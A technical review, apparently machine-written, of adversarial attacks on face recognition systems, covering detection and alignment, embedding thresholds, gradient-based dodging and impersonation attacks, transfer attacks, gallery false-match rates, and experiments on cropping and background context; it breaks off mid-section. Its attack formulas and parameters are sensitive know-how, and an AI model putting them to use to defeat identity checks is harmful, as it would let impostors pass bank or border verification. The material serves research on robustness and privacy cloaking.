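# Adversarial Robustness of Face Recognition Systems and the Role of Cropping and Context

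## How face recognition works and how it can be attacked

A face recognition system compares pictures of faces, either to check that somebody is who they claim to be or to find out which of many known people a picture shows. Phones use these systems to unlock, airports to check in passengers, banks to approve payments, and police to search photographs and footage. Modern systems use deep neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on large collections of labelled examples.

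Small, carefully computed changes to a picture can completely change the output of neural networks that process images, even when a person would notice little or nothing. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a network's ability to give the right output anyway its adversarial robustness. Much of the early work studied whole-image classifiers, which assign an entire photograph one label from a fixed list. A face recognition system discards most of the photograph before the recognition network runs, and it usually doesn't output a label, so findings about classifiers may or may not carry over.

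### From photograph to face crop

A face recognition system first has to find the face in a photograph. *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang et al., 2016) introduced MTCNN, a detector that many later studies use. MTCNN copies the photograph at several sizes so that one small search window can find both near and distant faces. A small network scans the copies and proposes windows that might contain a face. A larger network rejects most of the false candidates, and a third, more powerful network outputs the final box and five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The detector in *RetinaFace* (2019) also outputs a box and five landmarks, but does so in a single stage. If the detector finds no face, the process stops before recognition.

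The system uses the landmarks to align the face. It has a template of fixed positions for the five points and computes the similarity transformation (a rotation, scaling and shift) that brings the woman's landmarks closest to them. This transformation has four adjustable numbers (an angle, a scale factor and two shifts), whereas five points have ten coordinates, so the fit is almost always approximate. The transformation also cannot stretch the picture in only one direction, so a long face stays long. *ActGAN* (2020), a system for animating portraits, applies the transformation to the original photograph before cropping it.

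Detecting, aligning, cropping and resizing make up the front end, which produces the face crop. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), one of the standard recognition models, used crops of 112×112 pixels. If the woman's face filled a square 300 pixels wide in the snapshot, each pixel of the crop covers about seven pixels of the original. The front end also removes the context, which is everything in the photograph outside the face crop, including the beach, the friends, her clothes and most of her hair.

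Face recognition systems differ in how they prepare images before passing them to the network. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used tight face crops, adjusted for scale and position but not rotation, with input sizes from 96×96 to 224×224 pixels. Preparation also affects attacks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of face detector could cut an attack's success rate by up to 78%.

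### From face crop to decision

A colour crop of 112×112 pixels consists of 37,632 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The recognition model turns them into a much shorter list called the embedding, which has 512 numbers in ArcFace and 128 in FaceNet. The system then scales the embedding to length 1, so every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. The model is trained to put photographs of one person close together on that sphere and photographs of different people far apart.

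There are two common ways to train a network to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. Schroff and colleagues used triplets, each made up of two photographs of one person and one of somebody else, and penalised the network unless the matching pair was closer than the mismatched pair by a set margin. Deng and colleagues trained their network as a classifier. One of their training sets contained 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, and a final layer assigned each photograph to one of those people. To make the task harder, they added a penalty of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photograph's embedding and the centre of its own class, which forced the network to group each person's photographs more tightly. After training, they discarded the final layer and kept the part that produces embeddings.

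Comparing two faces is then simple geometry. Write f(x) for the embedding of a crop x. The distance between crops x and r is

d = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖²

and the system declares a match when d falls below a threshold δ. Many systems use cosine similarity instead, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1 this gives the same decisions, because multiplying out the square gives

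d = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(r)‖² − 2 f(x)·f(r) = 1 + 1 − 2cos = 2 − 2cos.

So d runs from 0, for embeddings that point the same way, to 4, for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that measures how well face recognition models resist attack, lists a threshold of 1.432 for ArcFace. Solving 1.432 = 2 − 2cos gives a cosine of 0.284, an angle of about 73 degrees. That is a good deal closer than chance would bring two unrelated directions, which in a space of 512 dimensions nearly always lie close to a right angle, where d is 2. The threshold ranges from 1.083 to 1.683 across the fifteen openly available models in the benchmark, so a distance of 1.5 means a match in one model and a mismatch in another.

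The system's operator chooses the threshold δ. Raising it makes the system accept more genuine pairs, but also more false ones. Schroff and colleagues define the false-accept rate as the share of different-person pairs whose distance is at or below the threshold. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) reports that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, recommends a false-accept rate of 0.1% for automated border control. Yang and colleagues instead used the threshold that worked best under the standard protocol of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set of face photographs. These two methods can produce different thresholds, so an attack that succeeds at a benchmark's threshold could fail at a border gate with a stricter threshold.

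### Checking one face, searching for one among many

Verification checks a face against one claimed identity, as when a traveller holds a passport up to a gate, while identification searches for a face among many. In both cases, engineers call the new face the probe and the stored reference faces the gallery. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) point out in *SphereFace* that identifying people the model has never met amounts to verifying the probe against every entry in the gallery. False matches therefore become more likely as the gallery grows. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, a stranger compared with 10,000 gallery entries would match about ten of them on average, so a large search needs a stricter threshold than a passport gate.

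Liu and colleagues also distinguish between closed-set and open-set recognition. In a closed-set system, the training data include everyone the system will ever have to recognise, so it can work as an ordinary classifier with one label per person. It can verify that two photographs show the same person by classifying both and checking that the labels agree. An open-set system has to handle people it was never trained on. It has no labels for them, so it compares faces by the distance between their embeddings. Most practical uses are open-set, because a new customer or employee can be added by storing one more embedding instead of retraining the network.

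A whole-image classifier would treat the beach snapshot differently. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked one such classifier, GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection into categories. This kind of classifier scales the photograph to the size it needs, computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. Sand, water and bystanders all affect those scores. The classifier doesn't compare the photograph with a stored one or require a score to pass a threshold, so it outputs a label however odd the picture is.

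### What an attack tries to do

Attackers on a face system have one of two goals. Dodging stops a person from being matched with their own stored photograph. Impersonation makes a person match somebody else, usually a chosen victim. Yang and colleagues write both as optimisation problems over the distance d. Let x be the attacker's original image, r the reference image and x′ the altered version of x:

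- dodging: choose x′ to make d(x′, r) as large as possible, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- impersonation: choose x′ to make d(x′, r) as small as possible, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In a dodging attack, the reference image r shows the same person as the input image x, and the attacker succeeds by pushing the distance between the two images above the threshold δ. In an impersonation attack, r shows the victim, and the attacker succeeds by bringing the distance below δ. A stricter (lower) threshold therefore makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so no setting protects against both.

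The number ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. Researchers most often use the ℓ∞ norm, which applies this limit to each pixel value separately. With a budget of 8/255, no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some researchers instead use the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change and so allows larger changes in a few places. Researchers summarise results with the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the system gives the answer the attacker wants.

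### Computing the perturbation

Attackers choose their changes using the gradient, because random changes would achieve almost nothing. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, how much the distance d would rise or fall if that value rose slightly. Software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure as in training.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest way of using it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It ignores how large each entry of the gradient is, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction. They wrote it for a classifier's training loss. Yang and colleagues put the face distance in its place, which for dodging gives

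x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ d(x, r)).

For impersonation, the plus becomes a minus because the attacker wants to reduce the distance. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the same sign change for classifiers, where it turns an attack that aims for any wrong label into one that aims for a particular label.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a crude step works because many small effects add up. If the network is roughly linear near x, with n input values and gradient entries of average magnitude m, then moving every value by ε in the direction that helps the attack changes the output by about ε·m·n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. For a face crop, n is 37,632. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and, if the gradient entries are all of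 similar size, shifts the output by only about ε·m·√n, which is nearly 200 times less. On GoogLeNet, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, caused a correctly labelled panda to be classified as a gibbon.

The straight-line picture holds only close to the starting image, and a single large step can overshoot. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that the method's designers built it for speed and did not aim for the smallest possible change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each:

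xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ d(xₜ, r))).

The formula again uses the face distance in place of their classifier loss. Here α is the step size, and "clip" brings any pixel value outside the budget back within it. This is the basic iterative method (BIM). A similar method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point inside the budget. Yang and colleagues found the two about equally strong and ran only BIM.

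The iterated attack is strong against the network that supplied the gradients. Against other networks it often does less well, because the steps chase peculiarities of that one network. Dong, Liao and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), addressed this by giving the attack a memory of earlier steps. Their momentum iterative method (MIM, also called MI-FGSM) keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign:

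gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ d(xₜ, r) / ‖∇ₓ d(xₜ, r)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives the gradient the same size at every step. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. With μ = 0 the method is the plain iterated attack; Yang and colleagues use μ = 1. They set the step size α to 1.5ε/T, where ε is the budget and T is the number of steps. With a budget of 8 and 20 steps, each step moves a pixel value by 0.6. Twenty steps in one direction would add up to 12, so clipping is needed to keep the change within 8.

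Some attacks on classifiers need more rebuilding than this. Carlini and Wagner's own method works on the raw scores that a classifier computes for its labels, and an embedding has no such scores. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a version around the matching threshold. For dodging, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(δ − d(x′, r), 0),

where c balances the two terms. The second term vanishes as soon as the distance reaches δ, and from then on the only thing left to minimise is the size of the change itself. So this attack looks for the smallest perturbation that does the job, whereas the sign-based ones look for the largest effect within a given budget.

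### What the attacker knows

All these formulas use the gradient, which is computed from the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and everything else needed to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this, as is normally the case when the target is a company's online service.

A black-box attacker can submit many slightly different images and infer from the responses how to change the image. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered this less practical because it takes so many queries, so *FACESEC*, another framework for testing face systems, uses transfer instead. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it, and submits the resulting image to the real target, where it may not work. Attackers improve their odds by using momentum when computing the perturbation,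 or by attacking several substitutes at once, on the reasoning that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another.

Tong and colleagues also describe intermediate cases, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its training data, or the reverse. They treat the result with full knowledge as a lower bound on a system's robustness and the result with no knowledge as an upper bound. These bounds are useful, but the lower one covers only attacks that have been tried, and a stronger attack could reduce it. Croft and colleagues also consider what the attacker knows about preprocessing, which most earlier work overlooked. An attacker may have an exact copy of the recognition model but not know which detector and resizing method the system uses before it.

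### Who attacks, and why

The obvious attacker is an impostor at a login, such as the criminal in Tong and colleagues' example who gets past a bank's face check and empties the victim's account. This attack requires impersonation, normally against a verification system. An impostor in front of a camera cannot edit pixels directly, so they have to wear or hold up something that produces the right pixels when the camera captures it.

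People who want to evade surveillance need dodging attacks. They typically have to evade an identification system, so their image must stay beyond the match threshold for every stored photograph of them, whatever the camera angle. The computation is the same whether their reasons for hiding are good or bad.

Some people alter their own photographs before posting them, so that a company or stranger who collects the pictures cannot match them to other images of the same person. Researchers call this cloaking. Croft and colleagues study attacks largely with this use in mind. Someone who cloaks a photograph controls every pixel of it, including the context around the face, but cannot control which detector finds the face, how tightly it crops, or which model computes the embedding, perhaps years later. The "attacker" here is the person whose privacy is at stake, and a more robust face recognition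 system leaves that person less protected.

Three questions matter to all of these people and to those who run the systems. How does a system that matches faces by distance behave differently under attack from one that assigns labels to whole photographs? How does cropping change the cues a model can use and the places where an attacker can interfere? Which proposed defences work against somebody who knows about them and tries to evade them?

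## Theory: how matching faces differs from classifying whole images

Attacks on classifiers and on face systems both push some quantity past a critical value. A whole-image classifier computes a score z for each label, and an image x keeps its correct label y as long as z_y is the highest. To change the label to k, an attacker has to close the gap z_y(x) − z_k(x). In a face system, an impersonator has to close the gap d(x, r) − δ, and a dodger the gap δ − d(x, r). If the network is roughly linear near x, the smallest change per pixel value that succeeds is about

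ε ≈ gap / ‖gradient of the gap‖₁,

which is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument solved for ε. The decision rule determines the gap, while the size of the image and the cropping affect the gradient.

### Label boundaries and match thresholds

A classifier assigns a label to every possible image, so an image that loses one label always gets another. An attacker who wants any wrong label can change the image just enough to cross the nearest boundary between labels.

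In an open-set face system, the stored embedding f(r) is the centre of a cap on the sphere. The system accepts a probe if its embedding falls inside that cap and returns "no match" otherwise. At the ArcFace threshold that Yang and colleagues list, about 73 degrees, the cap covers about three parts in 100 billion of the sphere.

Strangers' faces match far more often than they would if embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, because the embeddings of real faces bunch together in some parts of it. A face that lands in a crowded part matches unusually many people. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) treat the search for such faces as a covering problem, in which the attacker chooses a few points whose surrounding caps together contain as many people's embeddings as possible. They work with false-match rates of 1 in 10,000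 and 1 in 100,000.

The threshold determines how far an attacker has to turn an embedding. Suppose two photographs of one person lie 40 degrees apart and photographs of two strangers lie 90 degrees apart. With a threshold of 73 degrees, a dodger has to turn the embedding by at least 33 degrees and an impersonator by at least 17. With a threshold of 60 degrees, the figures become 20 and 30. Yet Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging. The pixel change required depends on the gradient as well as the angle, and a dodger can leave the matching region in any direction, whereas an impersonator has to move towards one particular point.

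Research on image classifiers gives some evidence of how much more an attack has to change an image to produce a chosen label rather than any wrong one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack. On the most robust networks tested, targeting a particular label raised the mean squared change per pixel value by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9 on average, so a typical change was 1.5 to 2 times as large. The paper also proves that this relative increase shrinks towards zero as images get larger, provided that no class is too concentrated and that every label keeps at least a fixed fraction of the space of images. A classifier with ten labels could well meet the second condition, but a face recognition system might not, because the images it accepts as one particular person may make up a vanishingly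 small fraction of all possible images.

The "no match" outcome also weakens the argument that successful attacks must exist. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove that adversarial examples must exist for certain classifiers. They note that if a classifier can answer "don't know", its labelled regions can be so small that the proof no longer applies, although an attacker can still easily push images into "don't know". A face recognition system could therefore, in principle, resist impersonation well but dodging badly.

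These differences come from the open-set decision rule and have little to do with faces, since a closed-set face recognition system has ordinary label boundaries. In tests by Tong and colleagues, the open-set systems were more vulnerable, which the geometry alone does not predict. Even an open-set search works much like a classifier. A classifier's last layer picks the label k with the highest value of w_k·h(x) + b_k, where h(x) is the output of the layer before it and w_k and b_k are learned numbers. A search picks the gallery entry with the highest value of f(r_k)·f(x), so the stored embeddings serve as the weights. If the system always returned the nearest entry, it would have label boundaries halfway between neighbouring entries, but the threshold adds the option of no match.

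### Searching a large gallery

Each gallery entry gives a stranger another chance of a false match. Suppose the gallery has N entries, every comparison has the same false-accept rate p, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that no entry matches is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a false-accept rate of p = 0.001 and N = 1,000 entries, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 entries it is about 10%. To reduce it to 1% with 1,000 entries, the operator needs a false-accept rate of about 1 in 100,000. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), a note from the US standards institute NIST, gives the same formula and the shortcut N·p. The shortcut only works when p is much smaller than 1/N. In the first example, it would give 100% instead of 63%.

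The independence assumption strongly affects how many searches produce a false match, even though the average number of false matches per search is N·p (1 in this example) with or without it. If one stranger in twenty falsely matches 20 people in the gallery and the other nineteen match nobody, the average is still 1, but only 5% of searches produce a false match.

*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, 2021) tested the formula with ArcFace on photographs of about 13,000 people and found that it somewhat overestimated false matches. The assumption of equal rates also failed, because false matches were almost four times as common between two women as between two men, and about ten times rarer between a woman and a man than between people of the same sex. A person's risk of a false match therefore depends on who else is in the gallery. When men made up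 90% of the gallery, they had a higher false-match rate than women, even though their rate was lower in one-to-one comparisons.

The formula also assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate constant as the gallery grows.

A larger gallery is more likely to contain a close lookalike, but it doesn't make any single comparison less reliable. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) reports that error rates per comparison stayed stable between 1,000 and 10,000 people. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes earlier work in which the similarity scores of non-matching people rose with gallery size, while the scores of genuine matches hardly changed.

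A large gallery therefore helps an attacker who can match anyone in it, such as an intruder who needs to pass as any one of 1,000 employees. If embeddings were evenly spread in 512 dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 strangers would typically be about 82 degrees away instead of 90, which would roughly halve the 17 degrees in the earlier example. A large gallery doesn't help an attacker who wants to impersonate one chosen person, because the chance of an accidental match with that person's entry is still 0.001. A search that returns only the best candidate may also return somebody else.

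### The number of pixels

A face crop is often smaller than the input of a whole-image classifier. If an attacker may change each of n values by up to ε, the largest change in the ℓ2 norm is ε√n. With ε = 8/255, this maximum is about 6.1 for a 112×112 colour crop and about 12.2 for a 224×224 colour image, a common size for classifiers.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that larger inputs make networks more vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implied that an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of input values, n, if the gradient entries keep the same average size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the entries shrink as n grows, because developers scale the random starting weights to keep signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. More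 inputs require smaller weights, which makes the gradient entries shrink like 1/√n. There are n of these entries, so their combined effect grows like √n. Going from 112×112 to 224×224 pixels quadruples n, so the same maximum change per pixel value has twice the effect.

The proof covers a broad class of untrained networks, but not residual networks, the type ArcFace uses, in which some connections skip layers. It also concerns a classifier's scores and training loss, and an embedding scaled to length 1 may behave differently.

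To see whether the pattern holds after training, they enlarged 32×32-pixel photographs to as much as 256×256 by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. Vulnerability still grew with √n, while accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, weakened this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. In another test, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on photographs with real detail at 256×256 than on shrunken copies, so shrinking an image is not automatically a defence.

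Shafahi and colleagues reply that the number of pixels does not by itself decide how robust a classifier can be. Their theorem concerns every possible classifier. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space of images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or lies within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least

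1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give this corrected form. U is the maximum density of the class, which equals 1 if the images fill the space evenly and grows as they bunch together. For ε = 6.1, U is multiplied by about 10⁻⁵², so the theorem makes adversarial examples almost certain unless U is enormous. It is enormous for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the fraction of the space that food photographs occupy at 96×96 pixels, and their figures imply a U above 10^25,000 for every kind of food. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is then negative, so it guarantees nothing.

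Shafahi and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, to separate the effect of pixel count from that of the data. They proved that replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged, except that ε becomes b·ε. They then compared digits enlarged to 56×56 with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both have ten labels and just over 3,000 values per image, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. They concluded that the spread of the data matters more than the number of pixels.

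The two arguments are compatible because the √n growth applies to networks as developers usually train them, while the theorem applies to the best possible classifier.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of image size by shrinking detailed images to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400, and training separate networks for each. For photographs of food, the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed was 5.6 times smaller at the largest size than at the smallest, even for the most robust networks. But the largest images contain 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 change was more than two and a half times larger. Whether larger images are more vulnerable therefore depends on how the change is measured. It is still unclear why the change needed per pixel falls as images get larger.

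Some arguments suggest that face crops are easier to defend against attack, and others suggest that they are harder. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) notes that natural images may vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows. Aligned faces probably vary even less, since the eyes, nose and mouth always fall in about the same places. By Shafahi and colleagues' reasoning, this concentration should help a defender. But different people's faces also lie close together, and concentrated classes are easy to defend only if they are well separated.

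### Two ways for a pixel to affect a face crop

Cropping changes how much of the model's input an attacker controls. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked an ImageNet classifier by changing only a randomly chosen share of the input values. When each value could change by at most ε, success depended almost entirely on that share multiplied by ε, and it dropped sharply only when the share fell below about 10%.

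If a face fills a 300×300-pixel square in a 1,600×1,200 photograph, an attacker who controls only that square controls 4.7% of the photograph. For a whole-image classifier, a budget of 8/255 on those pixels would be equivalent to about 0.4/255 on the entire image. For a face system, the same pixels make up the whole crop. The 0.4/255 figure is only a rough guide, because Godfrey and colleagues used scattered values and a face is one solid region.

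An attacker who controls only the background has 95% of the classifier's input and none of the crop, but can still affect the face system. Write the system as

f(W(x, θ(x))),

where x is the photograph and θ(x) is the detected position of the face, given as an angle, a scale and two shifts. W cuts out and resizes the crop, and f computes the embedding. By the chain rule, a small change to pixel value x_j affects the embedding by

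df/dx_j = J · (∂W/∂x_j + ∂W/∂θ · ∂θ/∂x_j),

where J holds the derivatives of the embedding with respect to the values in the crop.

The first term in the brackets is the direct route, with the crop's position held fixed. Each value in the crop is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the photograph, so pixels outside the crop have zero weight, and some inside it may too. Simple bilinear resizing uses only the four pixels nearest each sampling point, so shrinking a face from 300 to 112 pixels wide this way skips about 44% of the face's pixels. Methods that average over larger areas use them all.

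The second term is the pixel's indirect effect, which comes from moving the crop. A detector's output depends on the surroundings of a face as well as the face itself, so ∂θ/∂x_j can be nonzero for a pixel outside the crop. The resulting change in the crop's pixel values can exceed the perturbation budget. For example, at an edge where brightness rises by 50 levels per pixel, shifting the crop by half a pixel changes the values by 25 levels, about three times the usual budget of 8, even though the attacker has altered nothing inside the crop.

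Still, the indirect route gives an attacker much less control. It can change only the four numbers in θ, which shift, rotate or resize the view of the same face, whereas the direct route can change all 37,632 values. The indirect route seems better suited to dodging than to impersonation, since misaligning a photograph would not generally make it resemble a chosen victim. Alignment also dampens landmark errors. A least-squares fit matches the average position of the five landmarks, so a five-pixel error in one landmark moves the centre of the fit by only one pixel, along with some rotation and rescaling.

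The chain rule covers only smooth changes, so the gradient doesn't capture abrupt changes in the detector's decisions. Detectors discard candidate boxes that score below a cut-off and choose between overlapping ones. A small change to the image can change one of these decisions, so that the system finds no face or crops somebody else's.

A whole-image classifier usually resizes every photograph the same way, so θ is constant and only the direct route exists. If it cuts out a fixed central square, the pixels outside that square have no effect. Many experiments on faces also leave out the indirect route. Yang and colleagues, for example, cropped the face images before attacking them, which holds θ fixed. Pasting an altered crop back into its photograph and running the front end again might produce a crop that doesn't line up with the old one, and only experiments can measure how much that matters.

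### Why theory cannot rank real systems

The theory can't predict which of two trained models is easier to attack without the gap and gradient for each, which researchers have to measure. Even with those measurements, the linear estimate holds only close to the original image. The limits on the best possible classifier don't help either, because they depend on the exact distribution of real images, which Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge nobody can know.

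Any measured ranking would also depend on the threshold δ the operator chooses, because changing it changes how much perturbation an attack on a face model needs, even when the network stays the same. A classifier that always outputs its highest-scoring label has no such threshold. Face models and whole-image classifiers also differ in training data, architecture and task, so comparing the robustness of ArcFace with that of an ImageNet classifier would not isolate the effect of cropping.

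## Experiments that remove the face or its surroundings

Cropping removes information that might help identify a person. To find out how much, researchers cover or cut away part of a photograph and count how often people or programs still identify the person correctly.

### Matching people without seeing their faces

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) ran three tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each test had 6,000 pairs, and the researchers averaged the answers of ten workers for each pair. A single worker would probably make more mistakes than the group.

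With the original photographs, the workers judged 99.20% of the 6,000 pairs correctly. The researchers then blacked out almost everything except the face, though parts of the hair, ears and neck sometimes stayed visible, and accuracy fell to 97.53%. When they instead covered the face and left the rest, the workers still got 94.27% right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The high score without faces largely reflects the contents of this collection, which consists of news photographs. Two pictures of the same person may come from the same kind of event, or even have the same backdrop. Many of the people are also famous, so some workers may have recognised a politician from the hair and the podium. The score would probably be much lower for holiday snapshots taken years apart.

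Kumar and colleagues concluded that face recognition programs should ignore everything outside the face, because context could raise their benchmark scores without helping in real use. Their own program used only the face and scored 85.29%, lower than people who couldn't see the face. Recognition models have improved greatly since then.

### Ears, foreheads and the edge of the crop

Some parts of the head are more useful than others for identifying someone. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people from US federal agencies who had experience or training in comparing faces. Each trial showed photographs of two similar-looking people, plus a third, completely covered photograph of one of them. The specialists could uncover the cheeks, chin, ears, eyes, eyebrows, forehead, mouth, neck or nose, one at a time, before deciding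 which of the two people it showed. They earned 100 points for a right answer and lost 200 for a wrong one. They could uncover the first feature without penalty but lost 30 points for each further one, which discouraged them from uncovering more than they needed.

Specialists who could choose the features made 76% of their decisions after seeing one feature. Ears accounted for 74% of their correct one-feature decisions. For other specialists, the researchers fixed the order using ratings of how similar each feature looked in the two candidates. These specialists stopped after one feature in 55% of trials when the most different feature came first, and in 35% when the most similar came first. They stayed about as accurate in the second case by uncovering more features.

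Across all the one-feature trials, specialists who saw only the ears were right 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval starts at 88%. Specialists who saw only the forehead were right 94% of the time, but that interval starts at 71%, which is consistent with 16 right answers out of 17. The evidence is therefore much firmer for ears than for foreheads. Specialists who saw only the chin were wrong every time, but there were only three such trials.

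These percentages probably overstate how useful each feature is on its own. Specialists could move on to another feature if the first wasn't enough, so the one-feature trials include many of the easier cases. They also saw both candidates' whole faces before choosing a feature, and tended to pick ones that looked different. On the other hand, the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult photographs. Most of the people in them were white or East Asian, so the ranking may not hold for other groups.

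Specialists rarely chose the forehead. Similarly, in a survey reported in *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children*, 63 of 120 practitioners said they compared the ears, and only two named the forehead. *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021), an article from the University of New South Wales, reports that accuracy improved by 6% after researchers directed people to ears and facial marks. Hahn and colleagues note that such training also led people to accept more false matches.

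Hair seems to be a less reliable guide. *Looking Beyond the Face*, an eye-tracking experiment with 98 people, found that wrong answers were associated with longer looks at the mouth and hair. Looking at hair may not cause the mistakes, since people may search the whole picture when a pair is difficult. But hair changes between photographs far more easily than ears do.

The usual face crop can include both ears and the forehead. The alignment template in the public ArcFace code puts the eyes about 35 pixels apart and 52 pixels below the top of the 112-pixel crop. Adults' pupils are typically about 63 millimetres apart, so each pixel covers about 1.8 millimetres and the whole crop about 20 centimetres. The crop therefore extends roughly 9 centimetres above the eyes, enough for the forehead and usually some hair, and about 10 centimetres to each side of the nose, enough for both ears if the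 person faces the camera. The chin falls near the bottom edge.

An ear 6 centimetres tall would occupy about 34 pixels of the crop's height but perhaps only ten of its width, because it is almost edge-on to the camera. Turning the head hides one ear. Whether ears count as context depends on the system, because other systems prepare the face differently. FaceNet used tight crops, while *DeepFace* (2014) located six points for a first alignment and then 67 more for a three-dimensional one. Forensic specialists find ears useful, but that does not show how much ArcFace relies on them.

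### Recognising people from a blank wall

Programs can detect differences in a background that people would not notice. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, took six collections of face photographs and cut a small patch containing no face or hair from one corner of every picture. He used the bottom right corner for the ORL collection and the top left for the others. He trained a program to work out whose photograph each patch came from.

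The program computed 2,633 measurements of each patch, including its texture, edges and brightness. It gave more weight to the measurements that best distinguished people in the training photographs, then found the closest match. For most collections, Shamir trained it on 80% of each person's photographs and tested it on the rest. He repeated this with 50 random splits and averaged the results.

| Collection | People | What the patch showed | Chance | Accuracy |
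|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | Usually some clothing | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | Blank background | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | Apparently blank background | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | Apparently blank background | 2.6% | 58% |
| Essex | 100 | Backgrounds that differ by design | 1% | 97% |
| Yale B | 10 | The same scene behind everyone | 10% | 99% |
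| Colour FERET | 994 | Background, often apparently blank | 0.1% | 13.5% |

The Essex result is unsurprising, because the creators of that collection intentionally gave each person a different background. The JAFFE and Yale B results are more worrying, because the backgrounds in those collections look the same from person to person. Shamir blames artefacts of the photography. If all of a person's photographs come from one session, small peculiarities of that session's lighting or camera settings can appear in every picture. He suggests photographing each person on several days.

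He also proposes a correction for inflated scores. If a method recognises a share C of the face images, a program recognises a share B of the background patches, and there are N people, then the method's true accuracy is supposed to be

P = C − (B − 1/N).

This correction is too harsh. On JAFFE, a method that recognised every face would get P = 1 − (0.94 − 0.10) = 0.16. The formula gives no credit for photographs that could also be identified from the background, even if the method recognised the face. Comparing B with C is still useful as a warning.

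Cropping removes the background, but the same lighting also affects the face. Shamir therefore warns that a high score may be misleading even if the method uses only the face area. A better test would use photographs from separate sessions, so that the method has to match faces despite changes in lighting and camera settings.

### Backgrounds in whole-image classification

Collections of object photographs have similar problems. Shamir describes work by Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo on Caltech 101, then a popular test of object recognition. They found that a very simple method could outperform the leading systems of the time without analysing what the objects looked like.

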